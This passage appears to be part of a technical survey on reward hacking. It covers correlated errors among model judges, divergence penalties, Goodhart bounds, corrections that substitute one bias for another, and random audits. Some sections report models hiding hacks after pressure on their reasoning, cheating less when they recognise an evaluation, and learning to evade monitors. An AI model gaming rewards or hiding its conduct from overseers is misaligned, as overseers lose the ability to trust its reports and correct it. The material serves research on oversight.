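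The choice of starting model seems to matter more than the method of estimating uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares common uncertainty-aware reward models and finds that their size and initialization affect accuracy and calibration most.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Using judges from different companies may not prevent shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied public records of models' multiple-choice answers. In a set of 349 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. In a set of 71 models, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% by chance.

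Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this, since two accurate models that both gave the right answer would appear to share a mistake. But Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, with human ratings as the standard.

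Some of the models also judged the others' answers. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. Training a system against such a judge would reward the system for learning the judge's mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more two models agree than their accuracy would predict. They had nine models judge answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. In a separate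 comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula for the equivalent number of independent judges to a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each of the 1,000 items, and their most common answer counted as correct.

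The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for a simulated panel of equally accurate but independent judges. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

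All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. A penalty on disagreement would have been zero for all 29 errors. People also disagreed about many of the items, so some of these answers may be defensible readings. But differences in difficulty, measured by that human disagreement, explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall, or about 14% with a finer measure.

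Kohli also tried standard methods of giving more weight to better judges. These closed at most 11% of the shortfall, even when they could use the correct answers to set the weights. A panel with more independent errors would do better, but whether judges come from different companies is a poor guide to whether they err independently. To find out, the overseer has to compare the judges' mistakes on outputs whose true value has been measured. These outputs should preferably come from the system under training, since it will use its own outputs to exploit the panel.

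## Penalties on departure from trusted behaviour

An overseer who can't tell whether report C's data are genuine can still calculate how likely a language model is to write any given text. The overseer can therefore measure and penalize how far the policy in training has moved from its reference policy, the trusted earlier version. The hope is that the proxy is reliable on the kind of output the reference policy produces, and that the large gaps occur on other kinds of output. Like Baumol and Oates's river standard, such a penalty avoids having to put a value on the harm itself.

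### Two measures of distance

RLHF usually penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The main alternative is the *chi-squared divergence*, written χ². If π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the trained policy and the reference policy produce output y, then

KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y))

χ² = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1

where each sum runs over all possible outputs. Both measures start from the ratio π(y)/π₀(y), which is how many times more often the trained policy produces y. KL is the average logarithm of this ratio over the trained policy's outputs, and χ² is the average ratio minus one. An output that has become 1,000 times more common therefore counts as 6.9 in the first average and as 1,000 in the second.

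The two can differ on which of two changes is larger. In the table, the reference policy writes reports like A half the time, reports like B almost half the time, and reports like C, which contain invented data, once in a thousand. One change produces more reports like B, and the other more like C.

| Policy | Like A | Like B | Like C | Average proxy score | Average true value | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
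| Reference | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 7.00 | 6.50 | 0 | 0 |
| More like B | 10% | 89.9% | 0.1% | 7.80 | 6.90 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| More like C | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% | 7.10 | 6.28 | 0.15 | 2.40 |

The helpful change is the larger departure from the reference policy by KL divergence, but the harmful change is larger by χ² divergence. If the overseer subtracts half the KL divergence from the average proxy score, both changes still look like improvements on the reference policy. If it subtracts half the χ² divergence instead, only the helpful change does.

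### A guarantee based on correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy. The proxy must have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations the reference policy encounters and the actions it takes in them. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it is under the reference policy. The proxy can be very wrong about behaviour that the reference policy never shows, so the definition fits many proxies that Skalse and colleagues' strict standard would rule out.

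One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes, because higher speeds accompany shorter commutes when people drive normally. But self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

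Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true reward. Let Δu and Δv be the changes in the average proxy and true rewards when the trained policy replaces the reference policy, each measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

Δv ≥ (1/r) · (Δu − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

The bound has a short proof. In standardized units, the proxy equals r times the true reward plus an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². So Δu equals r · Δv plus the change in the average error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change in the error is at most √(1 − r²) · √χ², and rearranging gives the bound.

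In the example, r is 0.94. It is high even though the proxy overrates C by seven points, because the reference policy rarely writes reports like C. Under the bound, writing more reports like B must raise the average true value by at least 0.29 points, and the actual gain is 0.40. Writing more reports like C can lower it by at most 0.23 points, and the actual loss is 0.22. The overseer can calculate these limits without knowing which reports the proxy overrates.

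### Learning the correlation

But r depends on true values, so the overseer must measure some of them. This takes much less measurement than estimating the gap on every output, because r is a single number for the whole reference policy. The overseer can estimate r before training starts by auditing a sample of that policy's outputs.

A small sample can still mislead badly. An audit of 100 reports in the example has about a 90% chance of including none like C. If it includes none, the audited values will correlate perfectly with the proxy scores (r = 1). The overseer would then apply no penalty, because Laidlaw and colleagues' formula makes the penalty's weight proportional to √(1 − r²). The error on C is rare under the reference policy, so the audit is likely to miss it, but training can make it common.

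Their experiments used true rewards differently. They tried a range of penalty weights in five environments and reported results for the weight that gave the highest true reward. The table shows these results, and higher numbers are better throughout.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy without a penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
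|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than its reference policy. The χ² penalty improved on the reference policy in all five cases, while the KL penalty made almost no difference to pandemic policy and slightly worsened insulin dosing.

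Much of the advantage came from what the penalty compared. The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies take in the same situation. By that measure, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step is almost unchanged, but the small differences add up until the patient's glucose leaves the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compared how often each policy reached each situation and took each action there. A KL penalty on this broader comparison scored −48.9 on insulin, nearly as good as χ². The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer but differ for agents that work in many steps. The broader one is harder to measure because a second neural network has to estimate it from samples.

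### Very large errors at very low cost

The KL penalty is weakest when the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that in this case some policies reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

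For example, let the reference policy produce an error larger than t with probability 1/t³. A trained policy raises that probability to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before.

| Error larger than | Frequency under the reference policy | Frequency under the trained policy | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1.06 | 10⁴ |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 10⁶ |
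| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

In every row, the large errors add at least 10 points to the average proxy score. The KL divergence nevertheless falls toward zero, because the policy needs to exploit errors less often as each one adds more to the score. Nearly all outputs are unchanged, so the average true value hardly moves as long as true value has no heavy tail. Unlike the KL divergence, the χ² divergence rises as the errors get larger.

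The result reverses if errors and true value are independent and both light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty then raises the average true value without limit, provided that true value has no upper limit. They doubt that the two are independent in practice.

Their result shows that harmful policies exist, not that training will find them. With a fixed penalty weight, they think training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence. They consider failure more likely if developers adjust the weight to hold the divergence at a target. Capping the reward would prevent this failure but can cause other problems. For instance, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

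Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. The team then searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Llama was so unlikely to write the highest-scoring one that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This suggests light tails, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

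A stronger attack has since produced heavier tails in the reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a small policy to generate token sequences, which need not form sensible text, for a reward model to score. With a KL penalty, the reward kept rising while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. With penalties based on *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures that includes log(1 + χ²), the separate score leveled off instead of falling.

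The reason is that the two kinds of limit have different optimal policies. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the optimal policy multiplies an output's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), where U is the output's proxy score. If β is 0.25, one extra point of proxy score makes this factor about 55 times larger, and the share of reports like C rises from 0.1% to about 10%. Under a limit on χ², the factor grows only in proportion to how far the score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 7, the factor for C is twice the factor for B, and C makes up 0.4% of reports.

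Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a class of heavy-tailed rewards, a limit on Rényi divergence also limits the average proxy reward. The theorem doesn't show that true value rises. Their experimental comparison is also a little uneven. They gave every penalty the same weight, but the Rényi divergences they tested are at least as large as KL for any given change in the policy, so those penalties were stronger. Guarantees for KL-penalized learning are limited too. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves several guarantees for imperfect reward models, but assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

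### Stopping before the true reward can fall

The overseer could also stop training early. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for when to stop. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A reward is a direction in the same space, and the angle θ between the proxy reward and the true reward measures how much they differ.

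At first, training moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction. A policy can't do more of everything at once, so it eventually reaches a boundary and has to turn. If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy, its angle with the true reward could be as large as φ + θ. The step might lower the true reward once that sum exceeds 90 degrees, which happens when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its largest possible value. With θ at 30 degrees, the overseer should stop when the gain per unit of distance is less than half of that maximum.

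Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated environments with randomly generated pairs of rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops optimization as soon as any reward within the angle θ could decrease, even though the true reward would have kept rising in most cases.

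The rule needs an upper limit on θ, which the researchers knew because they had generated both rewards. An overseer could estimate it from expert judgments of true value. If the limit is too high, the system only stops sooner than necessary. If it is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule.

### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep Laidlaw and colleagues' assumption about correlation but train the policy for the worst true reward that fits it. Their bound is

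Δv ≥ r · Δu − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − Δu²)

Raising the proxy at all requires some movement away from the reference policy, and r already accounts for that movement's effect on the true reward. Only the remaining movement, χ² − Δu², can do further harm. For the change toward reports like B, counting only the remaining movement raises the guaranteed gain from 0.29 points to 0.38, close to the real gain of 0.40.

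In the same five environments, the new method generally did much better than the earlier one on the worst reward consistent with r, which is the quantity it optimizes. Its results on the true reward were mixed. It scored higher than the earlier method on pandemic policy (−11.0 against −12.8) but lower on watering tomatoes (8.24 against 9.10) and the chatbot (16.32 against 16.51). On the chatbot, an ensemble of reward models scored 16.12 and the reference policy scored 15.97. The earlier method had an advantage on the true reward because its developers had used that reward to choose its penalty weight, whereas Liu and colleagues chose r by worst-case performance.

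Performance depends heavily on the assumed correlation r. In the tomato-watering task, the reference policy scored 5.96. Training with r between 0.2 and 0.6 gave scores from 6.65 to 8.24, but an r of 0.1, or of 0.7 and above, gave scores of about 1 or less. So assuming a weaker correlation is not always safer.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose r without true labels. They suggest measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behavior and calculating a confidence interval for r. If 100 labels gave a correlation of 0.7, the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.58 to 0.79, and a cautious overseer could train with the lower figure. But the standard formula for this interval assumes roughly normal data, so it would not protect an overseer whose sample had missed every report like C.

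### What the overseer gives up

A distance penalty covers some errors that ensemble variance misses. Even if every judge gives report C a 9, the penalty still rises when a policy starts writing many such reports, but only because the reference policy rarely writes them. If 30% of the reference policy's reports already had invented data, a policy that wrote only such reports could have a KL divergence from it of just 1.2, compared with 6.9 if the share were one in a thousand.

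In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) quantify this dependence for systems trained with automatic checkers. A policy's probability of producing a wrong answer that the checker accepts differs from the reference policy's by at most √(KL/2). If the reference policy does this 2% of the time and the KL divergence is 0.005, the trained policy does it at most 7% of the time. The bound limits the size of the change but not its direction. The penalty does not depend on which accepted answers are wrong, so it cannot guarantee fewer errors without also losing correct answers.

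The penalty can preserve errors that training would have removed. In one *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) experiment, training was already shifting a model from hacks toward correct answers. A stronger KL penalty stopped that shift and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The penalty also applies to good outputs when they are unusual. An original report worth 10 that the reference policy writes once in a thousand attempts receives the same penalty as report C. The pandemic results show how much this can limit improvement. The χ² penalty improved the score from −12.26 to −11.17, while training on the true reward reached −2.65. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the dilemma for an overseer without a good reference policy: a strong penalty keeps performance near that policy's level, and a weak one lets the system exploit the proxy again.

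Periodically replacing the reference policy with the current policy is one way to relax the limit. In theory, k rounds of training with a KL penalty of weight β should end at the same policy as one round with weight β/k, since each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of e^(U/β). But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that these resets gave a significantly higher true reward than a single round, at a similar proxy reward. Its explanation is that the result depends on the path training takes as well as the policy it would eventually reach. Resets also give the overseer a chance to audit the new reference policy and measure r again. Without that audit, any errors the policy has picked up become part of the behaviour treated as trusted in the next round.

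## What happens when a system is trained against the gap estimate

Suppose past audits have shown that invented data tend to be too tidy, so the overseer estimates the gap with a detector that penalizes reports for overly tidy data. The detector gives report C an estimated gap of 7 and the other reports none, which is enough for the overseer to choose B over C. But if the overseer also uses the detector in training, the system will start to produce new reports in response to it.

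### The estimate as a new proxy

Let ĝ be the estimated gap. With λ at 1, the penalized score is U − ĝ, and its own gap is

(U − ĝ) − V = (U − V) − ĝ

The gap is the amount by which a proxy score exceeds an output's true value. If the overseer subtracts an estimate of the gap from the proxy score, the penalized score still differs from the true value by the true gap minus the estimated one. The penalized score is therefore a new proxy, and it overrates every output whose gap the estimate understates. Training for a high penalized score favors those outputs.

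After more training, the system might write two new kinds of report. Report D has invented data with realistic noise added. Report E has real data but draws conclusions that the data don't support.

| Report | Proxy score | True value | Estimated gap | Penalized score | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 | 7 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 9 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| E | 9 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 5 |

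D and E both beat B, but for different reasons. D contains invented data, as C does, but without the tidiness that gave C away, so the estimate has become less accurate on the outputs that training now produces. E has a flaw that the estimate never covered, and training now favors it because tidy invented data no longer score well. New examples of invented data could teach the detector to catch D but would not help with E, which the overseer can penalize only after finding a way to check conclusions.

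Few flaws in written reports are as easy to catch as the tampering in Countdown-Code, where the penalty worked.

### Removing one of two correlated biases

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study what happens when an overseer knows that a reward model overvalues one feature, such as length, and subtracts that feature's contribution from the score. Their simplest model gives each answer three measurements, which can stand for length (φ₁), confidence (φ₂) and accuracy (φ₃). Only accuracy has true value, but the proxy rewards all three:

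V = wφ₃

U = aφ₁ + bφ₂ + wφ₃

Under the reference policy, the three features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Length has a correlation of ρ with confidence and σ with accuracy, and confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. Training maximizes the score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy.

Because the features are normally distributed and the score is linear, the optimal policy's usual reweighting by e^(U/β) shifts the averages and leaves the spread unchanged. A reward of a for length raises average length by a/β and changes the average of every other feature by a/β times its correlation with length. Removing that reward reverses these shifts:

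change in length = −a/β

change in confidence = −ρa/β

change in true value = −σaw/β

Let a = b = w = 1, β = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, which means that long answers tend to be less confident. The table shows the averages before and after the correction for three values of σ. The gap in the last column is the score used in training minus the true value.

| σ, correlation of length with accuracy | Length | Confidence | True value | Gap |
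|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 → −0.2 | 1.2 → 2.0 | 2.6 → 2.0 | 3.0 → 2.0 |
| 0 | 1.2 → −0.8 | 1.2 → 2.0 | 2.0 → 2.0 | 2.4 → 2.0 |
| −0.3 | 0.6 → −1.4 | 1.2 → 2.0 | 1.4 → 2.0 | 1.8 → 2.0 |

The correction makes the answers in every row shorter and more confident. Confidence rises because the reward for length had been lowering it. True value falls when longer answers are more accurate, because the reward for length had been improving accuracy as a side effect. When a and w are positive, the correction helps only if σ is negative, meaning the reference policy's longer answers tend to be less accurate.

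The new bias and the lost accuracy are separate effects of the same correction. The added confidence doesn't cause the loss, because the formula for true value doesn't contain ρ. The last column also shows that the gap alone isn't enough to judge a remedy, since the gap shrinks in the first row while true value falls and grows in the third while true value rises.

### Why the correction can pass its own test

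Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true value of every answer has been measured. An overseer who tested the correction on a standard benchmark would get the same results in all three rows of the table, because the rows differ only in how length and accuracy are related in the reference policy's own answers, which the benchmark does not contain.

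The theorem doesn't rule out learning from the reference policy's outputs. In the linear model, a large enough audit of them would reveal σ, although a real audit can miss rare flaws.

A correction can also depend heavily on which answers the overseer measured, even when the proxy and the reference policy stay the same. In a second version of the model, the proxy includes a squared-length term, so the reward for extra length varies with how long the answer already is. The overseer still summarizes the bias with one coefficient and subtracts that coefficient times length. When the audited answers are of average length, the estimated coefficient is 1.0, and the correction lowers true value by 0.10. When they are 1.5 standard deviations shorter on average, the coefficient is −1.4, so the correction rewards length. This raises true value by 0.14 because longer answers happen to be more accurate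 in this example.

### Length penalties in language models

To test the idea on a language model, Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against a larger reward model. They subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting four times. The table compares the results for λ = 0 and λ = 8.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
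|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so an overseer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the original model's level, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether accuracy fell because the model became more confident or because shorter answers left less room to work out the facts.

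Correlated biases don't always lead to substitution. In 14,375 responses to posters whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, eight language models wrote about 125 fewer characters when they endorsed the poster. A length penalty might therefore encourage flattery, but the training experiment found no statistically significant change in it.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections for length bias, using five reward models to select the best of several answers. One correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a pooled set of answers. But the reward is used to compare answers to the same prompt, and among those the correlation often remained or reversed. On school mathematics problems, the correlation was larger than before for four of the five models, and accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one. The other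 correction improved the true reward for four of the five models, so removing a known bias often helps.

In a survey of 30 published remedies, none had enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five lowered the true reward in at least one setting. Twelve others improved it on the trained policy's outputs, but the researchers had not checked whether the other biases had shifted.

### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

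Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the model did not become more honest. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

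If hacks increased in line with those features, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. An overseer who estimated the gap by counting mentions of hacking would have seen the count fall from 89 to 80, an apparent improvement, while the problem grew. Report D illustrates this kind of failure, in which a flaw remains after the sign of it disappears.

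In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that pressure on the reasoning suppressed the mentions. The comparison does not show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, since hacking can also increase in ordinary training. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported a similar finding in 2025.

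### Using the estimate only for evaluation

Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. An overseer can treat any gap estimate the same way, using it to judge a finished system but never to set rewards.

Suppose half of all training runs produce a system that hacks, and the estimate catches 80% of those systems without false alarms. If the developers discard every flagged run, only one in six of the remaining systems hacks. Training against the estimate instead might teach the systems to evade it. If the detection rate fell to 20% and half of the systems still hacked, 44% of the systems that passed would be hacking.

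The drawback is that developers have to discard whole runs, while a reward could have corrected individual outputs. They also get no protection from hacks that the estimate misses, however many runs they discard. If they keep changing the training data until a run passes, they are optimizing against the estimate themselves, although much more slowly than an algorithm that scores millions of outputs.

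A system may also behave differently when it recognizes an evaluation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results, which came from a couple of days' work, very tentative. If they hold up, an estimate can understate the gap in ordinary use even when developers don't train against it.

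### Updating the estimate or weakening the penalty

The overseer could instead train against the estimate and update it as the policy changes. Updating can restore the estimate's accuracy on outputs like report D, but each update needs new measurements of true value.

The number of audits an overseer needs depends on how common the flaw is. An overseer who audits outputs at random needs about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing a flaw that occurs once in a thousand, but only 59 if training raises its frequency to 5%. Finding an exploited flaw therefore takes fewer audits after a short training run than before one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend this order for testing a correction, and they advise developers to track at least length, confidence and flattery along with the true reward. But auditors have to recognize a flaw when they see it, and they have to adapt as the policy does, since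 a checklist from the last round would pass report E.

Weakening the penalty reduces the pressure to evade the estimate but leaves more of the original bias. In the linear model, removing only half the reward for length halves the change in true value, whether that change is good or bad. With σ at 0.3, even this half correction lowers true value, to 2.3 instead of 2.0, so it is best to make no correction. A weaker penalty helps more when the overseer has corrected in the right direction but subtracted too much.

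The trade-off is sharper when a penalty applies only if a monitor detects a violation. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes the incentives this creates. For example, if a violation adds 3 points to the reward and the penalty for getting caught is 10 points, breaking the rule increases the expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 30%. Raising the penalty to 30 points lowers this threshold to 10%. But it also triples the reward for learning to evade the monitor, because each percentage-point drop in the chance of detection now reduces the expected penalty by 0.3 points instead of 0.1.

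### Whether repeated correction converges

In the linear model, repeated correction brings the gap to zero, although true value can fall in the process. Once the overseer has removed the rewards for both length and confidence, the score is wφ₃.

Part of the fall comes from a change in scale. Lamparth and colleagues point out that removing a feature changes the size of the scores, which changes how far training moves the policy when β is fixed. The last column of the table removes this effect by adjusting β so that every policy has the same KL divergence as the uncorrected one. As before, ρ is −0.4 and σ is 0.3.

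| Rewards removed | True value with β fixed | True value at equal KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Length | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Confidence | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Both | 2.0 | 3.3 |

At equal divergence, correcting both biases gives the best result. An overseer who corrects the length bias first sees true value fall before it rises, and might give up after the first round. Correcting the confidence bias first avoids the fall, but to choose that order the overseer would need to know how length and confidence correlate with true value.

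This success depends on a short, known list of biases and exact estimates of each. Written answers can differ in too many ways to list. Lamparth and colleagues say that even their full set of tests can certify only "no substitution within the measured panel." They warn that each round of correction may create the bias that the next round has to remove.

Such a process could settle without eliminating the gap. Suppose each round of correction removes 80% of the current average gap, and the training that follows adds 2 points. Starting from 7, the gap goes to 3.4, then 2.7, then 2.5, where it stays. In general, the gap settles at the amount added per round divided by the share each correction removes. Shorter rounds of training could lower this level if they gave the system less opportunity to find new flaws, but they would require more frequent audits.

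However, the new gap per round may not stay constant. Baum argues that more training can make a system better at evading its monitor, and that improving the monitor helps but leads to a cat-and-mouse game. If evasion improves faster than detection, the gap grows each round. Even if the process eventually settled, it could be too dangerous for a system capable of major harm, because a single undetected violation along the way might be enough to cause that harm.

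## Audits and informed monitors as sources for the gap

To keep a gap estimate accurate during training, an overseer needs a steady supply of new measurements of true value. An overseer that has these measurements can also put them directly into the reward, without first using them to build a detector.

### Charging ten times the gap on a tenth of the outputs

Suppose an auditor can find the true value of any report by opening its sources, but the overseer can audit only one report in ten, chosen at random. The overseer penalizes each audited report by ten times the gap and does not penalize the others.

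Report C has a proxy score of 9 and a true value of 2, so it has a 10% chance of a charge of 70 and a 90% chance of no charge. Its expected charge is

0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 0 = 7

which is exactly its gap. The expected penalized score is therefore 2, the true value. In general, if the overseer audits with probability q and charges g/q when the auditor finds a gap of g, the expected charge is g on every output. The overseer doesn't have to guess in advance which reports have large gaps.

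The price is noise. The variance of the charge on C is

0.1 × 70² − 7² = 490 − 49 = 441

so its standard deviation is 21, three times the expected charge. The general formula for the variance is g²(1 − q)/q.

| Share of reports audited | Charge on C after an audit | Expected charge | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 7 | 4,851 | 70 |
| 10% | 70 | 7 | 441 | 21 |
| 50% | 14 | 7 | 49 | 7 |
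| 100% | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

This much noise makes the method useless for choosing among three reports. C keeps its score of 9 whenever the auditor skips it, so an overseer who takes the report with the highest penalized score still picks C 90% of the time. The noise matters less in training, which adjusts a policy using many outputs. The average penalty has a standard deviation of 1 across 441 reports like C, and 0.1 across 44,100. Over a long run, a system's penalized score averages about 2 for reports like C and about 7 for reports like B.

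In expectation, this is training on V, so the proxy now serves only to reduce noise. The overseer could drop it, reward each audited report with ten times its true value, and give the rest zero reward. That would raise the variance from 9 to 441 for B but lower it from 441 to 36 for C. Keeping the proxy is worthwhile if most reports are like B, with small gaps.

The method also depends on very large charges. If developers cap the charge at 20 to keep training stable, the expected charge is 2 on C and 1 on B. Both reports then have an expected score of 7, and the system has no reason to prefer B. Insolvency weakens a developer's legal liability in the same way, by limiting how much the developer can pay.

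### What a random audit requires

The audit has to be able to discover the truth. If the auditor notices invented data only half the time, the expected penalty on C falls to 3.5 and its expected score rises to 5.5, which is still below B's 7. B stays ahead as long as the auditor notices invented data more than two times in seven. Random errors in the auditor's figures average out, although the overseer multiplies them by ten along with the gap, and measuring their size would take a second independent auditor. Errors that the auditor shares with the proxy remain after averaging, so an auditor who only reread the text of report C would find no gap.

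The audits must also sample the policy's current outputs, each with a known probability, so that the penalty stays correct as the policy changes. An auditor who checked both data and conclusions would give average penalties of 7 and 5 to reports D and E, which the detector for tidy data missed, even if nobody had seen such reports before. Audits protect less well against rare disasters. If one output in 10,000 does serious harm, the overseer will audit a harmful one about once every 100,000 outputs, and the penalty does not undo the harm.

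Finally, the system must not be able to predict the audits or influence their results. If it could tell which reports the auditor would open, it could write those honestly, invent data in the others and never be penalized. The overseer can prevent this by randomly choosing which reports to audit after the system has finished its work. It is harder to stop a system from learning to write reports that mislead the auditor.

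### When the auditor also responds to rewards

The idea that rare checks can deter misconduct if penalties are large enough goes back to the economist Gary Becker. His 1968 article treated crime as a rational choice in which an offender weighs the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. Halving the chance of detection while doubling the fine leaves the expected fine unchanged, just as the penalty of ten times the gap makes up for auditing only a tenth of the reports.

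*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from Becker's reasoning. It studies two language models trained together, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to send an answer for checking. Both models respond to rewards, so the audit rate is no longer fixed.

Let Ω be what the solver gains from a misaligned answer, such as a persuasive but wrong one, and let P be what it loses if an audit exposes the answer. The solver is indifferent between good and bad conduct when

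chance of an audit = Ω / P

The auditor earns R for catching a misaligned answer, loses F for a false alarm and pays c for every audit. It is indifferent between auditing and not auditing when

share of misaligned answers = (F + c) / (R + F)

If misconduct were more common than this, the auditor would gain by checking everything, and the solver would start behaving well. If the solver always behaved well, the auditor would stop checking, and the solver would gain from misconduct again. This pair of rates is the only one at which neither model gains by changing its own rate.

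In the table, misconduct gains the solver 3 points, each audit costs the auditor 1, and a false alarm costs nothing extra.

| Penalty on the solver | Auditor's reward for a catch | Answers audited | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 30% | 10% |
| 30 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 20 | 30% | 5% |

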